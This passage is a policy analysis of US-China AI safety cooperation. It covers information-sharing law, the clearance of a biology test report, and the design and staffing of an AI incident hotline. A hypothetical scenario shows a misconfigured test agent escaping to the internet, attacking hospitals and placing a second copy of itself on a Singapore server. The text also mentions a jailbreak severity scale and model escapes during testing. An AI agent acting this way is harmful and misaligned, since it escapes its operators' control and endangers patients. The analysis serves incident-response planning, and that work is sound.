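American companies had refused Chinese requests for access before the June order. In April Anthropic announced that an earlier model, Claude Mythos, had found previously unknown software flaws. The company said it would not release the model to the public, but it offered selected organisations access through Project Glasswing so that they could find and fix weaknesses in their own systems. The project grew to 150 organisations in 15 countries. None was Chinese, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, turned down a request from a Chinese think tank, Brookings reports.

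The Chinese case for access is reasonable. A hospital in Chengdu may run the same software as one in Chicago, and criminals who get hold of a powerful hacking model could attack either. Chinese researchers argue that they can't judge a model's safety without using it. But a model that finds flaws in a Chinese hospital's network can also find them in an American one. American companies also accuse Chinese competitors of training models on the answers of American ones. Brookings' commentators accept that access could help Chinese defenders, but want to keep the subject off the agenda because it is, in Paul Triolo's words, "politically radioactive".

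They are right for now, and China could get some of the benefit in another way. If a Glasswing member finds a flaw in widely used open-source software, it can tell the software's maintainers, and the Chengdu hospital can install the fix along with everyone else. This wouldn't help with software that only Chinese organisations use. For that, Chinese defenders would need a capable model of their own.

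Quartz reported that in July Chinese authorities were discussing limits on foreign access to China's most capable models, while Washington was considering restricting American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. If China stopped publishing its best models, CAISI could no longer test them without permission.

Suspicion also affects more modest exchanges. Jeannette Chu, who handled export controls at the US embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010, argued in July that Washington should keep talking because the talks show where Chinese AI is going. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, quotes her asking whether Americans want to lose the chance to understand China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it". A Chinese security official who read her remarks could reasonably argue for sharing less information.

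### What Chinese law restricts

China's revised Law on Guarding State Secrets, in force since May 2024, covers information about national security, science and technology, the economy, and other fields. It also requires state bodies to protect "work secrets", which are not state secrets but could cause harm if leaked. A tester at a ministry's research centre therefore can't assume that a document without a secrecy stamp can be shared. Because a wrong guess could end a career, the tester will usually ask a superior or withhold the document.

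The Data Security Law of 2021 could also limit incident investigations. It bars anyone in China from giving data stored there to a foreign court or law-enforcement agency without official approval. If the FBI asked a Shanghai laboratory for the logs of an AI agent that had entered an American network, the laboratory would need that approval before sending them. Separate rules require a security assessment by the CAC before anyone exports "important data". The standard time limit is 45 working days, or about nine weeks, and the CAC can extend it. Since 2024 companies have had to apply for this assessment only if the authorities have told them, or announced publicly, that their data counts as important. This makes it easier to export ordinary business records, but files on dangerous biology or attacks on a power grid are much more likely to count as important.

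China has separate rules for software flaws. Since September 2021, makers of network products have had to report flaws in them to the industry ministry within two days of learning about them. Nobody may share details of an unpublished flaw with a foreign organisation other than the product's maker. In December 2021 the ministry suspended Alibaba's cloud business from an information-sharing partnership for six months, after the company had told the American foundation behind Log4j, a widely used program, about a severe flaw without promptly telling the ministry.

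These rules make Americans wary of warning Chinese companies. If CAISI told a Chinese manufacturer about a flaw in its routers, the Chinese government would know within two days, perhaps before the manufacturer had written a patch. Microsoft suggested in 2022 that Chinese state hackers were using more previously unknown flaws because of the reporting rule. The American government also keeps some flaws secret for its own spies to use, after several agencies review them. Each side therefore has reason to suspect that the other will exploit a reported flaw before patching it, so sending the patch with the warning is safest.

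In October 2026 China's Commerce Ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, some involving models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft would cover installing restricted models abroad but not using them through a website or app. The draft also exempts technology already public in papers or open-source releases. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) adds that, until a final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance.

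The proposal distinguishes using a model from receiving the technology behind it more clearly than the American letters do, but it adds another ministry to the process. A Chinese laboratory that wanted to explain an unpublished method for controlling AI agents might have to ask the Commerce Ministry about export rules, the CAC about data and its own superiors about secrecy. Publishing a method avoids most of the export problem in both countries, so the two governments could begin by agreeing on which methods each will publish.

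### What the companies know and will pass on

Companies own much of what the governments might exchange. Asia Society's analysts write that small teams inside the leading laboratories have the expertise in building and testing frontier models, and that any agreement will need a way to involve them.

Before the September talks, a source told Reuters that Washington had floated the idea of asking American and Chinese laboratories to "police themselves" and share information with each other to prevent AI-linked cyberattacks. Engineers could compare attacks faster than diplomats and with fewer misunderstandings, but they would still face all their companies' legal problems.

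Trade secrets are the most obvious of these. A company can lose legal protection for a secret if it does not take reasonable care to keep it. A federal employee who discloses a company's secret without authorisation can go to prison for up to a year. CAISI's testers therefore need the developer's written consent before they share anything confidential. They would want consent even if the law did not require it, because developers give CAISI early access voluntarily and could stop.

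Antitrust law is less of an obstacle than companies sometimes suggest. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission advised that properly designed exchanges of cyber-threat information were unlikely to break the law. Lawyers for American and Chinese AI companies would probably be comfortable with the companies comparing attempts to misuse their models. Competitors would take a much greater risk if they discussed prices or agreed to delay a product. An agreement to hold back new models until spring, for example, could lead to a lawsuit even if the motive was safety. The Justice Department can tell companies by letter whether it would challenge a plan, and Bessent's staff could ask the companies to apply for one before the first exchange.

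Companies also worry about liability. Suppose a developer tells Beijing that its model gave useful advice about a virus. If someone later uses the model to cause an outbreak, the victims' lawyers can try to obtain that message and use it to show that the company knew about the danger. A US government promise to keep the message confidential might not protect it in court.

Anthropic has promised the US government early access to important new models and their safeguards, quick notice of significant misuse, advance copies of its threat reports, and staff and computing power for joint research. These commitments do not mention passing the information on to other countries, though the company hopes they might become a template for global coordination. Washington would have to negotiate permission to share it separately. It would also have to negotiate with every other developer, because the deal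 that ended the June order bound only Anthropic.

A common scale for the severity of jailbreaks, which came out of that dispute, could make vulnerabilities easier to discuss. Anthropic is drafting it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score each jailbreak on how much new ability it gives an attacker, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easy it is to use, and how hard it is to discover. An American official could then tell Beijing that someone had found a severe jailbreak that might also work on Chinese models, without describing the jailbreak itself. The scale is still a proposal, and Anthropic names no Chinese company among its partners.

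### The nuclear precedent

Rivals have shared safety ideas before. In the early 1960s the United States began fitting some nuclear weapons with permissive action links, locks that prevent anyone from using a weapon without a code from higher command. American officials wanted the Soviet Union to have similar protection, because a Soviet officer who launched a weapon without orders could start a war that neither government wanted. In December 1962 John McNaughton, the Pentagon's general counsel, spoke publicly about such measures at an arms-control conference in Michigan, hoping Moscow would adopt the idea.

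This served Washington's interests because a lock makes a bomb harder to steal or misuse but no more powerful. McNaughton could also explain the principle without revealing how the American locks worked, and Soviet engineers could design their own.

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues in *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024) that this simplicity mattered. Countries can share a simple safety technology from a distance, but a complicated one requires long contact between engineers and therefore more trust. In AI, officials could explain in an afternoon that developers should keep a way to shut down an agent from outside the computer it runs on. Teaching another team to train a reliable filter for biology questions would take months of joint work, and the team would have to adjust the filter for each new model.

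The comparison is weaker in other ways. Methods that make a model follow instructions more reliably also make it a better product, and perhaps a better weapon. The two Cold War governments owned their bombs and could order their armed forces to install locks, but neither Bessent nor He Lifeng owns a frontier model. The Clinton administration also declined to share the lock technology with China in the 1990s, even though American and Chinese weapons scientists were in contact at the time. A good safety argument may not persuade officials who fear they will later have to defend the exchange to Congress.

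### Clearing a biology report

Suppose CAISI has tested an unreleased American model to see whether it helps people plan dangerous work with a virus. Sixty volunteers with basic laboratory training each wrote a plan. Half could use the model, and the other half could use only an internet search. Experts judged that 15 of the 30 plans written with the model would work, compared with 6 of the other 30. The developer then added a filter, and in a second trial the number of workable plans written with the model fell to 7 of 30. These figures are invented.

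Chinese developers may have models with the same ability within months, so Beijing has good reason to want the report. An American reviewer might go through it as follows.

| Part of the report | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Developer and model | Withhold until release | The company has not announced the product |
| Subject of the test | Summarise as "planning laboratory work with a dangerous virus" | The general danger is already public |
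| Name of the virus and procedure | Withhold | It would show an attacker which step experts worry about |
| Design of the trial | Send | Chinese testers can repeat it with a task of their own |
| Tasks and marking guide | Withhold, but send a harmless sample | A guide to correct answers is close to a set of instructions |
| Scores | Summarise | Exact figures show how strong an unreleased product is |
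| Records of the volunteers' conversations | Withhold | They contain the model's dangerous answers |
| A trick that got past the filter | Withhold until repaired, then send its severity | Others could use it in the meantime |
| The filter | Send the principle and the result of the second trial | The exact settings would help someone evade it |
| Intelligence about a group seeking the virus | Withhold | It could expose a source; a specific threat would go through the incident channel |
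| Weaknesses of the test | Send | Readers might otherwise trust the result too much |

The Chinese testers might then receive this message:

> In a controlled trial, access to a frontier model more than doubled the share of volunteers who wrote a viable plan for working with a dangerous virus. After the developer added a filter that checks both questions and answers, we found no clear difference between volunteers using the model and those using internet search. The trial was small, and nobody carried out the plans. We attach the trial's design and a harmless sample task.

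Several people have to approve even these few sentences. The developer consents to the summary of its results, a biosecurity specialist checks that the sample task is harmless, and an export lawyer reviews the attachment. The agency that supplied the intelligence confirms that nothing in the message hints at that intelligence. Someone on Bessent's staff then settles any disagreement. This could take weeks if they started from nothing. With a table like this one agreed in advance, they might finish in two or three days, because they would argue only about the exceptions.

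One of them should also read the message as a Chinese analyst would. Only a handful of American companies build frontier models, so if one launched a model with a new biology filter the week after the message was sent, the analyst could guess whose product CAISI had tested. The reviewer could hold the message until after the launch or ask the developer whether it objects.

Chinese testers might still suspect that CAISI had chosen a result that made American safeguards look good. They couldn't check the scores, but they could use the attached design to run their own trial on a Chinese model. If they wanted to send the results back, Chinese reviewers would have to decide whether these contained state secrets, work secrets or important data.

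## Staffing and running the incident channel

Clearing a biology report in two or three days would be quick, but patients could die in that time if an AI agent had shut down a hospital's computers. The people who run the incident channel may have an hour or two to do what other officials do in weeks. They can do this only if they settle most questions before an incident.

### What stands behind a working line

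The original hotline, which Washington and Moscow opened in 1963 after the Cuban Missile Crisis, was a teleprinter link rather than a telephone. Each side wrote in its own language and the other translated. Writing takes longer than talking, but it gives both governments an exact wording to check and pass on. Writing is also safer now that AI can imitate a minister's voice well enough to fool a duty officer.

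Each end of the channel needs someone on duty at all hours. Staffing one position for all 168 hours of the week takes just over four people working 40 hours each, or five to six allowing for holidays and training. A desk with a duty officer and a translator therefore needs about 11 people. At $250,000 a person, including overheads, they would cost about $2.75 million a year, more than a quarter of CAISI's $10 million allocation. A government office that is already staffed overnight could do the job for less.

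The translators have to know the technology. If an American wrote that "an agent is operating in your hospital networks", meaning an AI agent, a translator who chose the Chinese word for a secret agent would be describing a software fault as espionage.

Technical assessors can be on call at home if they have security clearances and a secure way to read the evidence. Four of them could each take one week a month. They have to judge whether an intruder behaves like an AI model or a human hacker, and whether it is still active. They also have to identify which company might be able to stop it, and they need a phone number that reaches that company at night.

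A standard form saves time and leaves less room for misunderstanding. Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh, of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, suggest that the two governments adapt existing schemes for describing incidents, such as the OECD's common reporting framework. A simple version might ask for the following:

Anyone sending a message on the incident channel states the type of message (test, question, first notice, update or closing), what happened, where and when, and whether it is still going on. They then state what their side knows about the AI system, what it does not know, what it has done, what it asks the other side to do, and when it will write again.

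The form has no space for blame, which would take longest to agree on and would help least in the first hours.

Each desk also needs written authority to use the form. The duty officer should be able to confirm that a message arrived and ask a question without consulting anyone. A more senior official would have to approve an admission that the country's own model had caused harm. That official, who may be on a plane when the message comes, needs a deputy with full power to decide.

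The channel is easier to equip than to staff. Both desks need encrypted terminals and a backup route that avoids the public internet, in case an AI-driven attack disables the main one. Operators on the Washington–Moscow hotline exchanged test messages every hour. Such tests show that the equipment works and that an operator is present, but the governments would have to hold unannounced exercises to find out whether the senior official answers the phone at 3 a.m.

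### The US-Russian centres

The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers in Washington and Moscow are the most developed example of such desks. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to create them in 1987 and opened them in 1988. The American centre is in the State Department and is staffed day and night, while the Russian one belongs to the Defence Ministry. A State Department official directs the American centre, and the deputy is a senior military officer, traditionally from the Air Force, according to Elmgren and Koh.

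Most of the centres' work is routine. Under a 1988 agreement, for example, each country gives at least 24 hours' notice before launching a long-range ballistic missile, including the planned date, launch area and landing area. The messages follow fixed formats, so an officer can quickly see what each is about. Under New START, the last treaty limiting the two countries' long-range nuclear weapons, they exchanged more than 25,000 notifications between 2011 and early 2023, or nearly six a day. Officers who handle that many ordinary messages know the equipment and will notice an unusual one.

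That routine depended on New START. Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023 and stopped sending the notifications it required, although it promised to continue the launch notices under the 1988 agreement. New START expired in February 2026, which ended the requirement to send most of the messages the two centres had exchanged.

In 2013 Washington and Moscow agreed to use the centres for messages about serious cyber incidents as well, and in October 2016 the Obama administration sent a warning through them about Russian interference in the American election. The message arrived, but it could not settle a dispute over something Washington believed Moscow had done on purpose. Such a line is much more useful when both governments want to stop the same thing.

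No treaty requires the United States and China to send each other daily notices about AI, so the staff running the channel in each country would have to create their own routine, perhaps with a weekly test and a monthly summary of minor incidents. Without one, the first real message might go to people who had never used the system.

### The existing lines to Beijing

Washington and Beijing already have, or have had, three emergency lines of their own.

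| Line | Who is at each end | What it was for | Drawback in an AI incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing-Washington hotline, opened in 1998 | The two presidents' offices | Conversations between leaders | Both leaders must agree to talk, and neither can explain what a model did |
| Defense Telephone Link, opened in 2008 | The two defence ministries | Calls between senior defence officials | Setting up a call takes 48 hours' notice |
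| Cybercrime hotline, agreed in 2015 | Law-enforcement and security departments | Problems with requests for help in cybercrime cases | It depended on a dialogue that lapsed after 2017 |

The Defense Telephone Link requires 48 hours' notice, which Elmgren and Koh cite as one of its main weaknesses. This delay makes it poorly suited to emergencies. If an AI agent got into a power station on Monday morning, the two sides could not use the link to discuss it until Wednesday.

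The cybercrime hotline is the most worrying precedent for the AI channel because the two have similar origins. Barack Obama and Xi announced the hotline at a Washington summit as part of a new ministerial dialogue on cybercrime, and officials opened it the following year. Trump's first administration replaced that dialogue with another, which met once, in October 2017. Neither government appears to have described using the hotline in an emergency. Unlike the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, it had no permanent office, so no one was responsible for maintaining it when the meetings stopped.

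### Four crises in which China did not answer

On 7 May 1999, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade during NATO's war against Yugoslavia, killing three Chinese journalists. President Bill Clinton called it a mistake. Elmgren and Koh report that calls on the Beijing-Washington hotline went unanswered. President Jiang Zemin spoke to Clinton by telephone a week after the bombing, so the problem was a lack of political will rather than equipment. Jiang could have taken the call earlier, but he would have been accepting an American explanation while crowds were throwing stones at the US embassy in Beijing.

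In April 2001, a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane near Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and the 24 Americans made an emergency landing on the island. Calls on the hotline again went unanswered, at first probably because of procedure. China's leaders depended on their own military for an account of the collision, and no official below them could safely say anything to the Americans until the leaders had agreed on a position. Politics better explains the rest of the delay, since China held the crew for 11 days, until Washington sent a letter saying it was "very sorry".

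In August 2022, US House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan, which China claims as its territory. China cancelled several sets of military talks in protest and left the Defense Telephone Link dormant, though it never formally suspended the link. This was again a failure of will, because China stayed silent on purpose. The 48-hour rule can't explain the silence, since the press had reported Pelosi's plans weeks earlier, leaving plenty of time to arrange a call.

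Unwillingness to talk was also the main problem in February 2023. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart. China's defence ministry refused and later said that Washington had not created the right atmosphere. Even if the minister had been willing, the rules would have been a problem, because they called for two days' notice and Austin wanted to talk immediately.

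Better equipment would not have helped in any of these cases. Better procedure might have helped a little, because it reduces the political will a reply requires. Taking Clinton's call was a political decision for Jiang. A duty officer with standing orders can confirm receipt of a written message without making a concession or asking China's leader for permission.

The four cases may also make the prospects for an AI channel look worse than they are. In each, Chinese leaders were angry about something the United States had done, and they could show it by refusing to talk. If an American AI agent were damaging Chinese hospitals, Beijing would want to talk because the Americans could help stop it. Beijing would be more reluctant to reply if the agent were Chinese and the hospitals American, because replying could amount to admitting responsibility.

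### The Elmgren and Koh proposal

Elmgren and Koh propose a channel for sudden AI incidents that need an urgent, large-scale response. It would cover malfunctions, loss of control, misuse by non-state actors, theft of a model by a third party, and accidental effects across borders. It would not cover slow problems, such as a model that gradually becomes less reliable. The two sides would exchange technical facts and leave questions of blame, intelligence and wider AI policy to other meetings. Attacks that one government clearly attributes to the other would also go elsewhere.

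That last exclusion is sensible in principle but will be hard to apply, because in the first hours the victim often can't tell an accident from an attack. Officials who had to decide which it was before using the channel would send nothing. The rule would work better if either side could use the channel until it had firm evidence that a hostile government was involved.

Participation would be voluntary, so the messages are called "notifications" rather than "reports", which suggests regulation. The Frontier Model Forum (2026) describes incident reporting as a formal notice to an authority after a specific event, usually because a law or agreement requires it. Information sharing, by contrast, is continuous and often informal. *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) also describes the September agreement as voluntary and compares it to Cold War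 confidence-building measures, which aimed to make rivals less opaque to each other and had no means of enforcement.

Elmgren and Koh want three tiers of use, building on the Forum's distinction between information sharing, incident reporting and incident response. The examples, approvals and deadlines below are illustrative.

| Tier | Example | Who could approve a message | When |
|---|---|---|---|
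| Information sharing | A summary of minor escapes during testing | The head of the desk | On a fixed day each month |
| Notification | An AI agent has entered a hospital network in the other country | The duty officer for a question; a senior official for an admission | Within six hours at most |
| Response | The agent is still spreading, and both countries have to shut down copies | Bessent and He Lifeng, or their deputies | Continuously until it stops |

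The idea of tiers should be familiar in Beijing. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2025) cites a Chinese white paper on national security that calls for "tiered management" and a rapid response to new security threats.

Elmgren and Koh suggest that the State Department host the American side with support from CAISI, and that China's Foreign Ministry (MFA) host the Chinese side, working with the CAC. State already runs the American Nuclear Risk Reduction Center, so it has people who know how to staff such a desk, and CAISI knows the AI companies. An American "AI Risk Reduction Center" could have a director from State and a deputy from CAISI.

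The American pairing is sensible, but it leaves out Bessent, who leads the Dialogue from the Treasury. A watch officer at State does not work for him, so the two departments would have to agree in writing that State runs the desk and that Bessent, or a deputy he names, approves messages that need a political decision.

China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs knows how to write to foreign governments, and the head of its arms control department has already co-chaired AI talks with Britain. But it can't order a company to switch off a model. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) has much more power over companies. Elmgren and Koh mention it as an alternative lead and add that it should take part under its government name, not as a party body. The CAC looks like the better choice for an emergency line, with a diplomat at the desk to check the wording.

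They hope that China will not demand concessions in return for joining. That depends on both governments feeling about equally exposed, which seems plausible after a summer in which AI agents broke into strangers' systems. This could change if one country came to think that only the other's models were dangerous.

### Civilian or military hosts

Elmgren and Koh prefer civilian hosts because political disputes easily disrupt military contacts. The balloon crisis supports their view. While the defence ministers were not speaking, Secretary of State Antony Blinken and Wang Yi, China's most senior diplomat, talked by phone and met in Munich two weeks later. Civilian agencies also regulate the companies that build frontier models. A message about a software accident would look more alarming from the Pentagon than from the State Department.

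The Pelosi crisis weakens their case for a civilian host, however. China cancelled military talks, but it also suspended civilian cooperation on climate change, drugs, transnational crime, criminal investigations and the return of illegal migrants. A channel with a civilian host is therefore safer, but China could still suspend it.

Some AI incidents are also military from the start. In one scenario from a Lawfare article on AI hotlines, an American autonomous weapon malfunctions or loses contact with its swarm in the South China Sea, and the US military wants to tell the Chinese military that the weapon's actions are unintended. A watch officer at the State Department might not know the weapon was there.

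Something close to this may already have happened. In *中美AI具体谈了什么？*, published on the Chinese business site Huxiu, Wang Zhiyuan (2026) summarises a CNN report from 18 September about an American special-operations analyst who used a chatbot during the conflict with Iran. The chatbot's report wrongly concluded that a Chinese cargo ship was taking nuclear weapons components to Iran. Aircraft had taken off for an operation to board the ship when a senior analyst reread the report and rejected it. Wang suggests a connection with the AI talks in New York, which began two days after CNN's story. The timing is weak evidence, because the two governments had been preparing for the talks since the summer.

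If American troops had boarded the ship, the Pentagon could have given the fastest honest explanation. A military line may be better for such cases, and Godek and Elmgren recommend adapting the Defense Telephone Link for military AI problems in the physical world. In September the two governments agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, but the Chinese statement contained few details, according to ABC News. A useful first test will be whether that work shortens the 48-hour notice.

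If the countries use separate civilian and military lines, they could receive two different accounts of the same event. The simplest safeguard is to put a military officer on the civilian desk, as the US Nuclear Risk Reduction Centre does with its deputy director, and to require staff on each line to forward messages that belong on the other. The two countries don't need to host the channel in the same kind of agency. The US State Department and Moscow's defence ministry have exchanged messages since 1988.

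### Who will staff the agreed channel

EconoTimes reported that by mid-November neither government had said who would staff the channel. In late September Wang wrote that no Chinese body had clearly taken on the job, and that the two sides had not agreed on who would decide what counted as a serious threat to national security. Xinhua's account of the November meeting in Shenzhen mentions a planned "action plan" for the whole relationship. That plan could assign the work, but the account doesn't indicate that it will.

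Bessent has described the channel as a way for either government to notify the other of a serious incident involving "its" models. If this means the country where a model was built sends the first message, it leaves a gap, because victims may notice the damage hours before the developer does. Both desks therefore need a form for asking questions as well as one for giving warnings.

Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, reported that experts saw room for cooperation through designated crisis protocols. In October Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, proposed a secure AI channel with China modelled on the Moscow hotline. The proposal is part of a six-point plan that also includes binding safety standards (IANS, *US senator proposes AI crisis hotline with China*, 2026). Trump and Xi had agreed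 on a channel two weeks earlier, but a law could give the American desk a budget and a permanent place in government.

### An attack on hospitals, hour by hour

Suppose both governments have set up desks by January, with State and CAISI on the American side and the MFA and the CAC on the Chinese side. Beijing is 13 hours ahead of Washington. A software company in Hangzhou is testing an AI agent on a copy of a hospital records program. Because of a configuration mistake, the agent can reach the internet, where it finds American hospitals that use the same program.

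| Washington | Beijing | What should happen | Where it could stall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friday, 6 p.m. | Saturday, 7 a.m. | Nurses in Ohio lose access to drug records and switch to paper | The hospital assumes it is ordinary ransomware and calls only its insurer |
| 7 p.m. | 8 a.m. | The hospital calls CISA, the US civilian cyber-defence agency, which has just had a similar call from Pennsylvania | The hospital has no duty to call CISA until the new federal rule takes effect |
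| 8:30 p.m. | 9:30 a.m. | A CAISI assessor watches the intruder read error messages and rewrite its code within seconds, and concludes that it is an AI agent | CAISI has nobody on call on a Friday night |
| 9 p.m. | 10 a.m. | State's duty officer fills in the form, and the NSA checks it for secrets | The NSA suspects espionage and wants to watch the intruder for another day |
| 10 p.m. | 11 a.m. | State sends the message, and the Chinese desk confirms receipt within ten minutes | The officer in Beijing waits for permission to confirm |
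| 11 p.m. | Noon | The CAC calls the cloud company whose addresses appear in the message, and the cloud company identifies its customer | The MFA has the message but can't get the CAC to act on a Saturday |
| 11:40 p.m. | 12:40 p.m. | The customer's engineers stop the agent and discover a second copy on a rented server in Singapore | The manager fears punishment and denies everything |
| Saturday, 1:15 a.m. | 2:15 p.m. | He Lifeng's deputy approves a reply | Reviewers worry that the company's logs contain important data or state secrets |
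| 2 a.m. | 3 p.m. | Washington asks Singapore to shut down the server | Each side thinks the other is making the call |
| 3 a.m. | 4 p.m. | Both desks confirm that the attack has stopped | A senator has already called it an act of war on television |

The American message at 10 p.m. might read:

> Question. Since about 6 p.m. Washington time, software that behaves like an AI agent has been locking staff accounts at 14 hospitals. It is still active. Much of its traffic comes from the attached addresses, which belong to a cloud company in Hangzhou. We do not know who runs it or why. Please find the customer using those addresses, stop the software and keep all records. We will write again at midnight.

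The NSA has good reasons to slow this message down. If the incident is Chinese espionage, sending the question would reveal to the spies that the Americans have found them, and the list of addresses may show how. But nurses are working without drug records while the NSA watches. A standing rule could give the agency 30 minutes to object, after which Bessent's deputy would decide.

Beijing's delay in confirming receipt is the most damaging delay and the least justified, since confirming reveals and admits nothing. Without confirmation, the Americans can't tell whether the Chinese staff are investigating, hiding something or haven't seen the message. By midnight, someone in Washington will suggest cutting off the cloud company's traffic, which could affect thousands of innocent customers and make Beijing think the United States has started an attack.

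The Chinese reply at 2:15 p.m. Beijing time is harder to approve:

> **First reply.** A company in Hangzhou was testing an AI agent, which reached the internet by mistake. The company stopped it at 12:40 p.m. Beijing time. A second copy may be running in Singapore, at the attached address. We do not know how it got there. Please tell us whether the activity has stopped.

Families of injured patients can use this to identify whom to sue. American officials would face the same problem if the countries' roles were reversed. The Center for American Progress reports that state attorneys general have opened investigations into OpenAI over its models' intrusion into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. A company under investigation will want its lawyers to read every sentence before it goes to Beijing. The desks could first send the address of the second copy, which Washington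 needs immediately, and explain the accident later.

Washington may not believe the explanation anyway. It can check part of it against the hospitals' records, which will show whether most of the activity stopped at 11:40 p.m. A stop at that time would prove that the Chinese desk had reached whoever controlled the agent, but not that the attack was an accident, since a spy agency could also have stopped on request. To establish that it was an accident, American testers would need to see the company's instructions to the agent and its logs. Godek and Elmgren want consultation and review after an incident to be a regular part of a US-China dialogue. The two teams could look at the evidence there.

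Without the new desks, an American official could still have called the Chinese embassy that night and hoped that someone there knew whom to contact in Beijing. The Defense Telephone Link requires 48 hours' notice, so if the Pentagon had asked for a call at 10 p.m. on Friday, the notice period would have ended at 10 p.m. on Sunday.

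## Keeping the arrangements alive through disputes and staff changes

The hospital example assumes that both desks have trained people on duty in January. The desks will need such people just as much in 2029, when most of the officials who set up the channel will have left and the two countries may be in a dispute over Taiwan or chips. He Lifeng will be 72, past the usual retirement age for Communist Party leaders, when the party holds its next congress in autumn 2027. Treasury secretaries seldom outlast the president who appointed them, and CAISI's testers have worked under three heads since April.

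### What helps a mechanism last

Fixed meetings probably matter most, because a government has to cancel a scheduled meeting to avoid it, and people notice. If nobody has scheduled the next meeting, the talks can lapse for two years without anyone deciding to end them. A narrow scope keeps other disputes out of the talks. Permanent staff remember what the last delegation promised, and a budget line pays them in years when no minister is interested. If the arrangement has a legal basis, a new government has to end it deliberately. Joint exercises teach new staff the procedure and reveal which posts are vacant.

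One agreement between the American and Chinese armed forces has lasted since 1998 with only some of these advantages.

### The maritime agreement

In January 1998 the U.S. Department of Defense and China's Ministry of National Defense signed the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement (MMCA). It set up regular talks on how the two countries' ships and aircraft can operate safely near each other.

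The main event is an annual meeting of two or three days, which the two countries take turns hosting. An admiral or general leads each delegation, which includes civilians from the defence and foreign ministries as well as officers who work at sea. Working groups of specialists study particular subjects and report to the annual meeting. The two sides can also agree to a special meeting about a specific problem. At the end of each annual meeting, the heads of delegation sign a summary in English and Chinese. They may publish the summary, but the details of the discussion stay private.

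The agreement requires very little of either government. Each pays its own costs if it has the money, and either can leave with three months' notice. But it works well through staff changes, because any admiral can lead a delegation and a new leader can read in the signed summaries what the last one agreed to.

The two militaries' maritime safety meetings have been irregular. The one in Shanghai in April 2002 was only the third annual meeting in four years, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *U.S., China Conclude Annual Maritime Safety Consultations* (2002). The Belgrade bombing and the Hainan collision both happened during those years. The agreement didn't prevent the collision, but the two militaries held a special meeting about it in Guam five months later.

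The talks later became more routine. U.S. Pacific Air Forces' *U.S., China Conclude Bilateral Maritime Talks* (2015) describes four days of discussion in Hawaii as part of a long-standing series. U.S. Indo-Pacific Command (2021) reported that the delegations met by video in December 2021, during the pandemic.

China suspended the talks in August 2022 over Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan. They resumed in April 2024 with a two-day working group meeting in Honolulu, which VOV World's *US, China resume negotiations on operational safety* describes as the first since December 2021. The South China Morning Post reports that another working group meeting and the annual session followed in November 2024. CGTN's *China, U.S. hold military maritime consultative agreement working group meeting* (2025) reports that both were held again in Hawaii in November 2025, so the talks also continued after the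 change from Biden to Trump.

*US-China Maritime Military Consultative Agreement*, from Nghiên cứu Biển Đông, a Vietnamese site on the South China Sea, cites critics who object that the agreement contains no binding commitments and that politics can interrupt it. Both objections are correct, but China stopped attending meetings in 2022 without ending the agreement, so when Biden and Xi decided in November 2023 to resume military talks, the two sides didn't have to renegotiate the format.

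This didn't make the restart any faster. The maritime talks resumed about five months after the leaders' decision, while the AI talks began four months after Trump and Xi agreed to them in May 2026. It helped at the meeting itself, because the specialists in Honolulu had two days for a subject they already knew. The New York meeting covered AI along with tariffs and rare earths in a few hours.

| What helps | Maritime agreement | AI arrangements, from what was public in late November 2026 |
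|---|---|---|
| Fixed meetings | Annual meeting, with working groups in between | One further exchange, due in November |
| Narrow scope | Safety of ships and aircraft | "Risks and benefits" of AI |
| Permanent staff | Existing military commands | Nobody named |
| Budget line | Each side pays if it has funds | None announced |
| Legal basis | Signed agreement, three months' notice to leave | Matching statements |
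| Joint exercises | None required | None announced |

The maritime talks have managed without their own budget because both militaries already employ people to keep ships from colliding. Hardly anyone in either government does equivalent work on AI, so an AI dialogue would need its own budget sooner.

### An AI dialogue on the same plan

Godek and Elmgren use the maritime agreement as the model for what they call a U.S.–China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue. It would have four functions:

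- developing shared definitions and categories for AI risks and incidents;
- routinely sharing information on risks, incidents and each country's domestic rules;
- setting up procedures for notifying each other of incidents;
- consulting after an incident and reviewing what happened.

The last function would improve the other three. If the two sides reviewed the hospital attack together, for example, they might find that the Chinese desk lost an hour because the American message gave the time without a date. They could then correct the form before the next emergency.

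A coordinating group would oversee several subgroups covering both civilian and military AI. Their members would include technical officials, cybersecurity specialists and people from AI companies. Adding companies, which own the frontier models, is the biggest change from the maritime talks. For military AI in the physical world, such as a drone that strays from its course, Godek and Elmgren propose adapting existing defence channels, including the maritime talks.

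The dialogue would be phased in. One cautious order would start with the coordinating group and a subgroup on definitions. Once both desks were working, monthly summaries of minor incidents could follow, and then a joint exercise with an invented incident. A full joint review could wait for a real incident. This order is illustrative, but it would put the least sensitive work first and give the staff something to do every month.

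A weakness of the proposal is that appointed representatives would lead it, as they did the Strategic and Economic Dialogue, a forum that brought cabinet members from the two countries together every year from 2009. Their leadership gave the forum access to both presidents, but Trump's first administration replaced it in 2017. The maritime talks, led by serving officers, have lasted much longer. An AI dialogue could use both approaches if the successors to Bessent and He Lifeng opened the annual meeting while career officials ran the subgroups on their own schedule.

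The two governments would also have to decide how the arrangement ends. Elmgren and Koh want the incident channel to have formal recognition and provisions for renewal. A renewal date makes officials review whether the channel works, but the channel could lapse if the date falls when the two countries aren't speaking. An agreement that continues until one side gives notice, with a review every two years, would be safer.

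### The disputes of July to November 2026

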